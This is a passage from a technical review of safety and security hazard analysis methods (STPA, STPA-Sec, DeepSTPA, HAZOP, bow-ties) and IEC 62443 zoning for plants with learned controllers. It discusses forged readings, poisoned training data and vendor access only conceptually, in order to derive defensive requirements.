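The process model and control algorithm are also less distinct in a trained network. Suppose the learned tank controller refills the tank on its usual schedule on the night when firefighters are drawing water. It might be treating demand as low, or it might be registering the high demand and following a bad rule. In a written program, better feedback could fix the first fault and a code change could fix the second, but in a network there may be no fact about which fault occurred. Developers would probably retrain the network on data from more varied nights in either case, without being able to check directly which fault they had corrected.

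None of this conflicts with STAMP's basic idea. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI system might operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards, which is the kind of accident STAMP was designed to explain. The difficulty is practical and lies mostly in the scenario step.

### A nuclear plant's start-up

*Application of STPA Methodology to Safety Analysis of Operation Automation System* (Kwon, Kim and Koo, 2020) applies STPA to a partly learned controller, a prototype built on a simulator at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. The prototype automates the start-up and shutdown of a nuclear plant and follows written rules for most of the procedure. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next, handles the stage that forms a bubble in the pressuriser, the vessel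 that regulates the coolant's pressure. Operators' practice varies at this stage.

The analysis begins well by identifying losses such as injury and contamination, and hazards such as an overheated reactor. It then adds "AI software failure" as a fifth hazard, which breaks the handbook's rule against naming components, and derives unsafe control actions for that hazard alone. The resulting entries include insufficient training data, data errors and inadequate testing. None of these possible causes of trouble is a command to the plant, and none is paired with a plant state that would make it dangerous.

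The requirements are just as general. For example, the training data must be sufficient and free of errors, and the switch from automatic to manual operation must work. An engineer could not use them to determine when a heater command would be unsafe. Most of this weakness comes from how the team applied STPA. With a closer application, they could have identified when heating is dangerous at each stage of forming the bubble, without examining the network's internals.

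### The 2023 survey and DeepSTPA

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers, selected from an initial 144 and published from 2015 to 2023, that apply STPA to systems with learned components. Eleven concern autonomous road vehicles, six concern mobile or collaborative robots, and five concern autonomous ships. Five of the 31 address security as well as safety. None studies a power grid, a water system or a process plant. The closest is a study of people operating the emergency shutdown system during ship-to-ship refuelling with liquefied natural gas, which the survey classes under ships.

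The gap is probably real, but the search exaggerates it. Qi and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for STPA or STAMP together with "machine learning", "learning enabled systems" or "robotics and autonomous systems". The last of these favours robots, and none would find a paper that uses only the term "artificial intelligence", as the title of the Korean paper does. Engineers already use STPA in process plants. *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025), for example, applies it to a backup cooling system for the refuelling pool at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. But few studies combine such a plant with a learned controller.

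Qi and colleagues found that only two of the 31 papers modelled how the system was developed as well as how it operated, although many failures of a learned model begin in its data or training. They also found that every paper treated the model as a single block. Their extension, DeepSTPA, changes the control structure to address both weaknesses.

The first change adds the training lifecycle to the diagram, with developers as controllers and their decisions as control actions. For a reinforcement-learning system, developers prepare the simulated environment and the reward, train the network, evaluate it and deploy it. An incomplete reward then counts as an unsafe control action by an identifiable person or team. For the water tank, the analysis would include the engineer who leaves valve wear out of the reward and whoever approves the historian data used for training. Where a controller is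 retrained every day, as in the Trane trials, training is itself a control loop with a daily command.

The second change divides the network into its layers and looks for unsafe actions inside it. Qi and colleagues tried both changes on a car's emergency-braking system that uses a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward (Q-value) of each possible action. The system takes the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary STPA can identify the failure to send a correct braking signal, and DeepSTPA adds possible explanations, such as a convolutional layer (which extracts features from its input) that discards too much detail, or a gap between the highest estimated Q-value and the true one.

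These entries are weaker than the handbook's examples. A gap between estimated and true Q-values is normal in a trained network, and the analysis doesn't identify road conditions in which this gap would make the car fail to brake. The proposed remedies are to vary the training data, balance exploration with known good actions, replay past experience during training, and add intermediate rewards. Deep Q-networks have used replay and some form of exploration since they were introduced, so part of this list describes what a developer would do anyway. The lifecycle extension seems the more useful of the two, since plant engineers can review a reward or a dataset but will rarely know what to do about an individual layer.

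The evidence that DeepSTPA improves on STPA is a six-row table of ratings by Qi and colleagues, who developed DeepSTPA. They rated STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively", but they also rated DeepSTPA as more costly and complex. The STPA results came from an earlier study of emergency braking by a different team. Qi and colleagues mainly compared the two control structures, reasoning that modelling more actions allows analysts to find more unsafe ones. This comparison favours the larger diagram almost by definition. They did not count the faults found or check the results using independent analysts or a known failure, although the fertiliser-plant study shows that all three are feasible.

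### Later attempts

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem, that a network's control logic is too widely distributed for an analyst to isolate the decision behind a command. It abandons tracing causes through the control structure and instead divides a mission into phases, tests the trained policy in each phase under disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delay, and uses the failures to revise the reward and the training.

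The demonstration used a simulated delivery drone that had to fly around a tree. Its success rate was 100% in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second, but fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The team concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second.

That conclusion is too generous. If the team flew 20 times at that wind speed, as it did in the scenarios it plotted, one failure is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 25%. A more basic problem is that the success rate counted hazardous flights as successes. Even in still air, where the drone scored 100%, it broke its minimum separation from the tree, which the team's own analysis lists as a hazard. The team changed the reward and added windier training in response, but has not yet published the results.

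Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that RL-STPA can't guarantee finding every loss scenario, that it finds correlations between conditions and failures without much causal understanding, and that it depends on the simulator. Its disturbances are random or environmental, and the wind-farm study showed that a controller trained on random errors can still do very badly against deliberately chosen ones.

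Other researchers analyse the system around the model rather than the model's internals. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) treats the learned model as an unreliable component and uses STPA to design safeguards around it. To reduce the labour, the researchers had a large language model draft much of the analysis for an app that recommends walking trails. It produced 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50, still several times the STPA handbook's suggested maximum. Drafting the hazards took minutes and cost under two dollars, so the bottleneck becomes human review of which hazards matter. A trail app is a poor guide to how well this would work in a chemical plant. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) also adapts STPA, into a guideline for teams that build AI systems.

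No independent evaluation of DeepSTPA or RL-STPA appears to have been published, and neither has a published test on an industrial process. The case for using them in a plant therefore rests on the reasoning behind them and on demonstrations by their inventors.

### What the claim of completeness covers

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete". This is convincing as a classification. A controller either gives a command or withholds it. A command it gives can come at the wrong time, last too long or end too soon, or be wrong in itself, including in size or direction. Any bad output from a learned tank controller falls under at least one of these types, whether the cause is drift, a misgeneralised goal or a forged reading.

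The classification doesn't help an engineer find the inputs that produce the bad output. Let U be the set of plant states in which some command a is unsafe. The third step of STPA describes U. To know whether a policy π will ever give the command there, an engineer has to find out whether

π(s + δ) = a for some state s in U,

where δ is the error in the measurements, accidental or deliberate. Nothing in the four types bears on that question, because they describe commands and contexts and not the policy. Nor can a team settle it by trying every input. With 100 sensors and only ten possible readings for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

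With a hand-written controller, the scenario step narrows the search because an engineer can read the logic backwards from the command to the conditions that trigger it. The resulting scenarios may still have gaps. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that analysts can check whether any are missing. This suggests that a complete set of action types does not guarantee a complete set of scenarios.

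A defender of STPA can reply that the method is meant to identify behaviour to prevent, not to predict what a controller will do. Leveson and Thomas describe the third step as identifying such behaviour however likely it is. For the tank, the analysis might yield the constraint that the inlet valve must not stay open while the true level is above two and a half metres. An engineer can write this constraint without knowing anything about the network, and a separate sensor and shut-off valve can enforce it. The constraint also remains valid when the developers retrain the model, whereas test results for the old weights may not. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies STPA to a neural controller supervised by a monitor, an arrangement that suits this approach.

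The reply justifies doing the first three steps for any learned controller with authority over equipment. It works less well where the danger can't be expressed as a simple limit. On the night of the fire, a low-level limit would start refilling the tank too late, because the hoses may draw water faster than the inlet can replace it. An engineer could require the controller to refill whenever demand is unusually high, but would then need a reliable measurement of demand and a way to check that the network responds to it. Meeting those needs raises the causal questions of the scenario step again.

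The constraint refers to the true water level, but any device that enforces it has to rely on a reading. If the monitor shares a depth sensor with the learned controller, a single stuck sensor or forged signal defeats both. The handbook covers forged signals at the scenario step, where analysts who want to include security ask how an adversary could have affected the feedback.

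## Adding attackers to hazard analysis

A forged depth reading can keep the tank's inlet valve open for just as long as a stuck depth sensor can. William Young and Nancy Leveson based STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA, on this similarity. In *An integrated approach to safety and security based on systems theory* (2014), they treat an attack as another possible cause of unsafe control, so the same team can analyse it alongside worn parts and mistaken assumptions.

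### Starting from the losses

Young and Leveson start from the losses the plant must avoid. The list of losses is short, changes slowly and doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is. Many security assessments start with threats instead. The team lists who might attack and which components have known weaknesses, then decides how to protect each component. This list is never complete because new weaknesses keep turning up, and an engineer can't tell from it which weaknesses could lead to a loss such as a flooded town.

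The analysts then follow the usual STPA steps. They treat a vulnerability as a constraint that the system doesn't adequately enforce. For the tank, one such constraint is that nothing except the water level may change the depth reading, and both a drifting sensor and an intruder can violate it. The first three steps give much the same results with or without an attacker, because holding the valve open above two and a half metres is dangerous whatever the reason. Attackers matter mainly in the fourth step, where analysts look for deliberate causes as well as accidental ones.

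A hazard analysis that includes attackers needs more scenarios than one that covers only accidental failures, because attackers can choose when to act. A sensor can fail at any time, but an intruder can wait until a tank is nearly full and silence the alarm before attacking.

### What STPA-SafeSec adds

An STPA control structure is abstract, so the arrow from the depth sensor to the PLC might stand for a single cable, or for a radio link, a network switch and a supplier's gateway. The choice of equipment has little effect on which commands are dangerous, but a large effect on where an intruder could interfere. *STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) therefore adds a second diagram of the real components and maps the abstract structure onto it. An analyst can start from a dangerous command, find the signal that could cause it, and look up the equipment that carries the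 signal. The mapping can also reveal that two signals that are separate in the abstract diagram, such as the depth reading and the high-level alarm, pass through the same switch.

STPA-SafeSec also treats security constraints as equal to safety constraints. The security constraints cover integrity (nobody may alter the depth reading without authority) and availability (the reading must arrive in time for the PLC to act on it). Because both sets of constraints refer to the same structure, analysts can check whether they conflict. For example, authenticating each reading might make it arrive too late to be useful.

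### A chiller plant, from loss to requirement

The most detailed industrial example is *Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems* (Khan and Madnick, 2020), from MIT. It applies Cybersafety, a refinement of STPA-Sec, to a plant that supplies chilled water to a large facility's buildings. Khan and Madnick focused on electrically driven centrifugal chillers, in which a fast-spinning compressor pumps the refrigerant.

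They began with two losses, physical damage to critical equipment and failure to supply chilled water. They chose these from the owner's point of view and left out injury to people, which is surprising because they list catastrophic failure from excess pressure as a hazard. The hazards are the chiller running outside its limits and its equipment starting in the wrong sequence or at the wrong time.

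The control structure extends beyond the machine. A PLC compares the water temperature with its setpoint and sends a speed command to the variable frequency drive that sets the motor's speed. The levels above the PLC consist of a distributed control system, the operators, the plant engineers, the managers and the regulators. Contractors and an outside monitoring service also have access to the chiller's controller.

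Khan and Madnick list ten unsafe control actions for one command, which increases the compressor's speed. For example, giving it before the lubricating oil is ready could destroy the compressor within minutes. They derive requirements from another of the ten, failing to speed the motor up when it is running at a critical speed. At these speeds the compressor resonates, which damages the bearings and the shaft, so engineers normally program the drive to skip them.

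| How the motor could stay at a damaging speed | Requirement |
|---|---|
| An intruder changes the drive's list of speeds to skip | The drive must not accept such changes over the network |
| Malware arrives with a maintenance contractor or through the monitoring service | Contractors must show that their equipment is clean, and hardware must make the monitoring link one-way |
| False commands override the operator's while the display looks normal | Operators must have a printed list of critical speeds and a separate speed reading |

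The separate reading would come from a sensor on the motor and a camera pointed at the sensor's readout, so it wouldn't depend on the control network. Operators would compare it with their display and shut the chiller down if the two didn't match. Khan and Madnick also trace the weakness to a management decision to approve a drive that accepts remote changes to these settings.

Some of these requirements would help even without an attacker. If a technician entered the wrong speeds by mistake, the printed list and the separate reading would expose the error in the same way. However, the shutdown rule has a drawback that the study doesn't pursue. Anyone who can falsify the ordinary display can now stop the chiller by creating a disagreement, which causes the second of the two losses.

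Khan and Madnick ran no separate safety and security analyses, so the gain from doing them jointly has to be inferred. A safety team would probably have known about the critical speeds, and a security team would probably have objected to a drive that accepts changes over the network. Khan and Madnick connected the two facts and traced them up to operators and managers. The connection wasn't new, because they cite a 2016 *Wired* article about damaging industrial motors remotely in this way. The case shows that analysts can trace a loss to a known weakness, but it is weaker evidence than the fertiliser-plant comparison that they would find an unknown one.

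### A power grid and a desalination plant

Friedberg and colleagues use the example of synchronous islanded generation, in which a local generator supplies a section of grid cut off from the rest. The generator must stay in step with the main grid, because reconnecting the two out of step can damage equipment. It therefore relies on measurements from outside the island, and a wrong or late measurement is dangerous whether a faulty link or an intruder caused it.

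The analysis reportedly shows which security weaknesses affect safety, and so which countermeasures are most valuable. Friedberg and colleagues argue that engineers often dismiss such weaknesses as non-critical because they don't fully understand the physical effects. A list of software flaws ranked by their severity on an office network would not reveal those effects.

Simone, Nakhal Akel and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking in Systems, Sifting Through Simulations*, went further and estimated the size of the harm. Their method, STPA-Sec/S, feeds unsafe control actions from STPA-Sec into a simulation. They applied it to a hypothetical plant that makes drinking water by forcing seawater through membranes at high pressure. If y(t) is the correct reading at time t, the controller receives

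y′(t) = f₁(t) + f₂(t) · y(t + f₃(t)),

where f₁ adds an error, f₂ rescales the reading and f₃ shifts it in time. A lost signal sets f₁ and f₂ to zero. A slowly growing f₁ could describe either a drifting sensor or a patient attacker, so the same model can represent accidents and attacks.

Simone and colleagues simulated two attacks on the control of the high-pressure pump. They ran each attack 250 times with different start times and durations, and each run covered a simulated week. In the first attack, a false reading of dangerously high pressure makes the controller slow the pump and eventually stop it. The plant produced 55% of its normal weekly output in the median run and less than 40% in the worst, while water quality hardly changed.

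In the second attack, the pump slows while a false reading of salt content hides the effect. The false reading affects two controllers, because the pump's controller uses it to adjust speed and another uses it to close the valve that keeps bad water out of the storage tank. Median output was higher than in the first attack, at 71%, but salty water reached the tank, and the team's index of water quality fell by 25% in the median run and more than 35% in the worst. The index is a rough guide to the danger for people drinking the water, because it averages over the week and could give a short burst of very salty water the same score as a long, mild lapse.

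Simone and colleagues also ran no separate analysis for comparison. A safety team working alone might have counted the first shutdown as a success because the protection worked as designed, while a security team might have identified the false readings without knowing which would cut production and which would spoil the water. In the simulation, staff would have to end an attack within about 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, to keep 90% of the week's output. A purely qualitative analysis could not have produced that figure. However, the figure depends on a model of an imaginary plant, so it illustrates the method and shouldn't guide a real emergency plan.

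### HAZOP, bow-ties and attack trees

Most process plants already have a HAZOP, and adding attackers to it may seem easier than starting an STPA. Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, tried this on a dam's spillway gate, which releases water when the reservoir is too full. They first did an ordinary HAZOP, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with five quantities, including the measured water level and the gate's position. This gave 18 deviations with accidental causes.

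They then considered how an attacker could cause two of the 18 deviations. In one, the level reading is lower than the true level, and in the other, no alarms reach the operator. Together they would leave the gate shut while the reservoir rises and nobody is warned. A HAZOP worksheet has one row for each deviation and nowhere to record that the same intruder could cause both. The original worksheet also lists redundant level sensors as a safeguard, although an intruder could falsify both sensors if they share a network. Frempong-Kore and colleagues say the pattern holds for all 18 deviations, but they leave the other 16 to future work.

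The second half of the study uses a bow-tie, a diagram with an unwanted event at its centre, here loss of control over the gate. Causes are on the left, consequences are on the right, and barriers lie on the paths between them. Analysts usually assume that the barriers fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that three barriers each fail once in 100 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. If all three rely on one network, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that an intruder controls it at the time, the combined failure rate rises to about one in 1,000. The chance of an intrusion is much harder to estimate than the chance that a valve fails, but even a small risk to the shared network can remove most of the protection that the extra barriers seem to provide.

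Analysts can add escalation factors, which are conditions that weaken barriers, to a bow-tie. Frempong-Kore and colleagues used them to include attacks on alarms and displays, but they point out that the usual procedure does not require a team to look for shared networks. STPA-SafeSec's diagram of real components is designed to expose such dependencies, and a team could draw a similar diagram for a bow-tie.

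An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top, and the branches below it show the steps or alternatives that would achieve it. An attack-defence tree also includes countermeasures. In 2018 work that Frempong-Kore and colleagues cite, Abdo and colleagues joined attack trees to a bow-tie for a chemical facility, so that one diagram covered both accidental and deliberate causes.

*Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA* (Altawairqi and Maarek, 2019) combines attack-defence trees with STPA. The top of the tree contains the attacker's aims, the middle contains the parts of an STPA control loop, and the bottom contains the weaknesses of actual components. The method also includes a profile of the attacker's skills and motives. The paper's example is a simplified blast furnace, based on an attack that damaged a German steel mill and became public in 2014.

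*Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews 19 joint methods, most of which merge or extend existing techniques. One of them, CLOPA, adds the probability of an attack to a standard calculation of how much protection a safety system must provide. Only a few methods deal specifically with conflicts between safety and security requirements.

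The HAZOP and bow-tie approach is practical because engineers already know the techniques and can build on earlier work, but its scope is narrower. The chiller analysis covered a purchasing decision and a contractor's access rights, which a worksheet organised around one gate's signals would probably omit.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics of STPA-Sec complain most often that it gives little help in thinking like an attacker. Altawairqi and Maarek write that STPA omits attackers' intentions and that STPA-Sec doesn't separate deliberate causes from accidental ones. Sun and colleagues report similar criticism from Schmittner and others, who in 2016 found STPA-Sec's guidance on deliberate causes hard to apply and its control loops lacking in security-related elements. An analyst may correctly conclude that a reading must not be falsified and still have no idea how skilled or well-resourced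 an attacker would need to be to falsify it.

A defender of Young and Leveson can argue that they left out attackers' aims on purpose, because owners know which losses they must prevent but can only guess who might attack and how skilled attackers will be in ten years. The requirement for a separate speed reading on the chiller is sound whoever the intruder is. Altawairqi and Maarek partly accept this argument, since they warn that attacker profiles should organise an analysis without ruling out other attackers. The argument is convincing for finding requirements, but less so for deciding which to fund first, because that depends partly on how easy each attack would be. Rival methods don't necessarily help with that decision either, as Frempong-Kore and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores attackers' skill and the ease of an attack.

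The results also depend heavily on the analyst. Alanen, Linnosmaa and colleagues examined twelve methods for Finland's nuclear industry in *Review of cybersecurity risk analysis methods and tools* (2022). One was STPA-Extension, another version of STPA that covers both safety and security. They judged its first three steps well defined but found that the last gives analysts little guidance for writing scenarios. They also note that it is hard to tell whether a control structure is complete, and that threats missing from the diagram need separate attention.

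Published examples contain slips that show how much care the analysis needs. One of the ten unsafe actions in the chiller study is failing to speed up the compressor when the water is colder than its setpoint. This looks backwards, because a faster compressor would cool the water further. In the steel-mill example, it is unsafe for the computer not to turn on cooling water when the hot-air valve closes, but the resulting requirement forbids the computer from turning the water on then.

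Every hazard analysis method depends on the people using it, and Alanen and colleagues credit STPA with consistent documentation. Analysts write each unsafe action in a set form and link it to a hazard, so a reader can find both mistakes by checking the entries against each other. A plant would still need someone to do this before an engineer acted on the requirement.

The number of scenarios is also a problem. Khan and Madnick describe the chiller controller's process model with eight variables, one with three possible states and seven with two. That gives 3 × 2⁷ = 384 combinations, and with four types of unsafe control action there are 1,536 cases for a single command. The HAZOP approach has the same problem once attackers can combine deviations. The spillway gate's 18 deviations form 153 pairs and more than 260,000 combinations of two or more, although many are impossible because, for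 instance, a reading can't be too high and too low at once. Simone and colleagues say that simulating every scenario would take too long for a complex system, and suggest that analysts rank the scenarios first.

Analysts can reduce the workload by pursuing only the actions that lead to the worst losses. One requirement may also cover many scenarios. For example, an independent measurement of the reservoir level, on its own network, protects against every scenario that relies on falsifying the main reading, as long as a person or system acts on that measurement. This is a strong argument for a smaller analysis where such a measurement exists. But a team that analyzes only one unsafe action out of ten, as in the chiller study, hasn't shown that the other nine need no further requirements.

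The shortage of fair comparisons is harder to answer. Sun and colleagues cite one comparative study, which found that STPA-based methods and a rival called UFoI-E were about equally complete for similar effort. UFoI-E treats both accidents and attacks as uncontrolled flows of energy or information. Sahay and colleagues compared STPA-Sec with a method called STRIDE on ships. They found that STPA-Sec was good at identifying hazards from interactions between components, while STRIDE was better at listing threats to individual components. Neither result suggests that STPA-Sec is clearly superior. According to Alanen and colleagues, a survey of 68 joint methods by Kavallieratos and colleagues calls for more careful validation against comparable criteria.

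Industrial experience can't yet make up for this. According to Alanen and colleagues, STPA-Extension had been used only in academic work as of 2022. They interviewed people in the Finnish nuclear industry about current practice but learned little because of confidentiality, so some plants may be using joint methods without publishing the results.

### The nearest case to a learned controller

None of the industrial cases above includes a learned controller, and Qi and colleagues' survey found none in a power grid, water system or process plant either.

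The closest example is a minor part of the chiller study. An outside company runs an energy management system that combines plant data with weather forecasts and energy prices, then uses "predictive analytics" to recommend efficient operating points. This resembles an advisory model, although Khan and Madnick don't say whether it learned from data. They give it the single responsibility of keeping its recommendations within the generator's limits, and they don't list any unsafe recommendations or their causes.

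A fuller study looks feasible. Sun and colleagues describe an extension of STPA-SafeSec that has been applied to the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant on which Jang and colleagues tested learned controllers. Analysts would have to add the model's training to the control structure, as DeepSTPA does. They could also add the model's developers and data suppliers, just as the chiller study includes the contractors and vendors who service the controller.

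## Security zones and what they can stop

A hazard analysis can show which signals to and from a learned controller could cause a loss. Engineers then have to decide which computers may send those signals, and over which connections. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Society of Automation (ISA) jointly publish the IEC 62443 series of standards for this. Its main method is to divide a plant into zones, which are groups of assets with shared security requirements, and to control the communication paths between them, called conduits.

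### Dividing a plant into zones

The right layout depends on the plant. ISA (2020), the part of the series on risk assessment, states that there is "no simple recipe" for securing a control system, because plants face different threats and their owners accept different amounts of risk. It sets out a sequence of steps instead.

The team first defines the system it will assess. For the water tank, this includes the depth sensor, PLC, valve, operator's display, historian and learned controller. It is less clear whether it includes the supplier's computers, where developers train the model. If the team draws the boundary at the plant's fence, the assessment will not cover tampering with the training data. *Zoning and Conduits for Railways* (Klarer and Schlehuber, 2022), a guide from the EU's cyber security agency, advises engineers to record connections to outside companies and cloud services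 at this stage.

The team next makes an initial assessment of how much harm a successful attack could do, such as flooding the area around the tank or leaving the town without water. It then divides the system into zones and conduits. ISA defines a conduit as a logical grouping of channels with common security requirements, so one conduit can cover all the traffic between the control room and the PLCs, whether by fibre or radio.

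Existing plants are harder to divide into zones than new ones. Klarer and Schlehuber suggest starting with two large zones, one for office devices and one for OT, with a buffer network between them. Firewalls then prevent any direct connection from the office to the plant. Engineers can divide the plant zone more finely later, when maintenance stoppages allow.

In a flow chart from ISAGCA, ISA's cyber security alliance, the team now compares the initial risk with the risk the owner will tolerate. If the initial risk is higher, the team assesses the zones and conduits in detail. It lists possible threats and, for each one, the source, the source's capability, the route the threat could take and the assets it could affect. It then chooses countermeasures and sets a target security level for each zone and conduit. Finally, it documents the requirements and asks the owner to approve them.

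A learned controller's accidental failures don't fit this list of threats. When a burst main pushes the tank controller outside its training conditions, the danger has no hostile source and no route through the network. A careful team might record it anyway, but nothing in the list would lead them to look for it. STPA is better at finding such failures because it doesn't start from threats.

### Requirements and security levels

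The standard groups security measures under seven foundational requirements. A European draft amendment to IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019), the part that covers individual components, explains each one. The examples here apply the requirements to the tank.

| Foundational requirement | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Who or what is connecting | The PLC accepts setpoints only from an identified computer |
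| Use control | What an identified user may do | A monitoring model can read the depth but can't change a setpoint |
| System integrity | Unauthorised changes | The server refuses to load an altered model file |
| Data confidentiality | Disclosure of information | Plant records stay encrypted on their way to the developer |
| Restricted data flow | Unnecessary traffic | Office computers can't reach the PLC |
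| Timely response to events | Reporting and correcting violations | Repeated failed logins raise an alarm |
| Resource availability | Loss of essential functions | A flood of network traffic doesn't stop the PLC |

The higher the security level, the more capable the attacker that the measures must withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple means and general skills. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means and knowledge of control systems, and level 4 covers those who also have extensive resources and strong motivation.

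A team can set a different level for each requirement. In the order of the table, the target for the tank's control zone might be

SL-T = (2, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3).

Confidentiality is rated only 1 because the depth of a town's water tank is not secret, while integrity is rated 3 because a false depth reading can cause an overflow.

The target level (SL-T) is the level the risk assessment requires. The capability level (SL-C) is what a product can provide if engineers configure it properly, and the achieved level (SL-A) is what the installed system provides. A PLC might be capable of level 3 for use control but achieve only level 1 because every technician logs in with the same password. The zone meets its target only if SL-A is at least as high as SL-T for each of the seven requirements, since a high level on one doesn't make up for a low level on another.

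These levels don't measure the quality of a controller's decisions. A learned controller could run in a zone that achieves level 4 throughout and still refill the tank by the clock on the night of the fire. Medam and Quinelato (2026) point out in *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* that a level also doesn't determine which rules an engineer should put in a firewall.

### A learned controller in an example architecture

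IEC 62443's reference model has much the same levels as the Purdue model. In the version that Cisco (2022) reproduces, basic control and safety instrumented systems are both at level 1, but they don't have to share a zone. ISAGCA recommends isolating safety systems in their own network segment as far as possible.

Suppose the tank's learned controller runs on a level 2 server and chooses the setpoint that the PLC follows. A buffer network like the one in the railway guide separates the plant from the office and the outside world. Five kinds of traffic matter in this setup.

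| Traffic | Route | What zoning can block | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Sensor to PLC to learned controller | Readings from a computer outside the zone | A wrong reading from the real sensor |
| Training data | Historian to buffer to developer | Connections back into the plant along the same route | Records that were already wrong in the historian |
| Model updates | Developer to buffer to learned controller | Files from an unapproved sender | A bad model from the approved developer |
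| Vendor connections | Supplier to buffer to the controller's server | Access outside an approved session, or onward to the PLC | Harmful changes by someone using a valid account |
| Commands | Learned controller to PLC | Changes to anything except the permitted setpoint | A permitted setpoint that is wrong for the conditions |

Zoning is most useful for containing an intruder. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who has broken into a corporate office and wants to reach a substation's control room. One stolen office password might be enough if the network has no zones, but zoning forces the attacker to also get through a conduit where the owner has concentrated the strongest checks. Spain's national cyber security institute, INCIBE, adds in *Zones and conduits, protecting our industrial network* (2018) that conduits should resist attempts to overwhelm them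 with traffic and stop other kinds of attack from spreading.

The vendor connection deserves particular attention because a learned controller gives the vendor more reasons to connect. A plant that retrained its model daily, as in the Trane cooling trials, would need a way to receive a new model each day. In *Unraveling Cybersecurity Myths in Chemical Manufacturing*, Ayala imagines an intruder entering a petrochemical plant through a vendor's remote access to an engineering workstation, access that staff may have thought was only for diagnostics.

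Rules on a conduit can limit both who connects and what they can do. Medam and Quinelato note that some older PLCs accept commands in Modbus, a common industrial protocol, from any sender. An identity check at the zone boundary can keep out unknown users, but it doesn't control whether a connected user reads a value or changes it. They therefore add a second rule that limits which functions a connected user can invoke. For a learned controller, engineers could match this rule to the model's authority. A monitoring or advisory model could only read values, while a model with authority over setpoints could also write to those setpoints but nothing else.

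Medam and Quinelato applied their method on paper to a car factory's network and derived 23 access rules, which covered 11 of the 13 security goals in scope. A second exercise, for a large battery installation, produced six more rules. Three of the rules had no equivalent in the standards they cited, including one that denies access by default to any user whose role nobody has classified. These exercises show that an engineer can trace a firewall rule back to the risk behind it, but they don't test whether the rules would stop an intruder.

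### Why a permitted command can still be wrong

A network rule examines a message and either passes or blocks it, but whether a command is safe depends on the state of the plant. For example, opening the tank's inlet valve is a sensible way to refill the tank at a depth of 1.5 metres, but leads to an overflow at 2.6 metres. A rule that examines only the message must either pass the command in both cases, which allows the overflow, or block it in both, which prevents the refill.

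Measurements have the same problem. A reading of 1.5 metres looks the same whether the water is at 1.5 metres or 2.6. Authentication shows which device sent the reading, and an integrity check shows that nobody altered it on the way. Readings from a sensor that is stuck or has been physically tampered with pass both checks.

Engineers can reduce the problem by checking values as well as senders. The part of IEC 62443 that covers components requires input validation, and a simple check could reject a depth of minus three metres or a setpoint above the tank's limit. False readings are harder to catch when they are plausible. In Chung and Zhang's simulated grid, the attacker caused voltage violations with only limited shifts in the readings. A range check tight enough to reject all such readings might also reject true ones during a real voltage problem, when accurate readings matter most.

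A device on the conduit could instead act as a process monitor, comparing each command with a separate measurement of the water level. Zoning can protect this monitor by keeping its sensor off the learned controller's network, but a hazard analysis has to determine which commands are safe at which depths.

### The claim of "little risk"

In *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, a May 2026 article in the trade magazine *Food Engineering*, former ISA president Scott Reynolds says that a company that follows IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones and conduits allow only the communication an owner explicitly permits, so the network will block an embedded model from communicating outside its zone unless the owner permits it.

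The article is largely about where manufacturers' data goes and who can access it, and Reynolds is mostly right about that. A model that can't connect to the outside can't send a plant's recipes to a supplier over the network, and an outsider can't reach it directly. He also advises keeping plant networks off the internet, which would stop staff from using public chatbots on them. Labs cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. This supports Reynolds's emphasis on access, although the breaches were in business systems and the figures don't show that better controls would have prevented them.

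The claim is wrong if it is meant to cover all the risks of embedded AI. A learned controller works through traffic that the owner has to permit. In the same article, Shahzad Khan, a consultant at Yokogawa, warns that poisoned data could skew a model's recommendations without operators noticing.

A defender of Reynolds could reply that IEC 62443 covers much more than zones. Other parts of the series deal with secure product development and with the companies that install and maintain equipment. Following them would make it harder to replace a tested model with an altered one, and easier to detect the swap. This reply is good for software tampering, but weaker for training data that was already false when an authorised engineer exported it, and it does not address distribution shift. In Jang and colleagues' simulations, more of the approved controllers were unsafe as conditions shifted, even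 with no intruder involved.

ISA itself made a similar claim in announcing a position paper on industrial AI, describing frameworks such as IEC 62443 as key to making AI systems transparent and reliable as well as secure (ISA, 2025). But none of IEC 62443's seven foundational requirements deals with whether people can understand a model's decisions. One of them, resource availability, helps keep a controller running but doesn't make its outputs correct.

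### The joint guidance of December 2025

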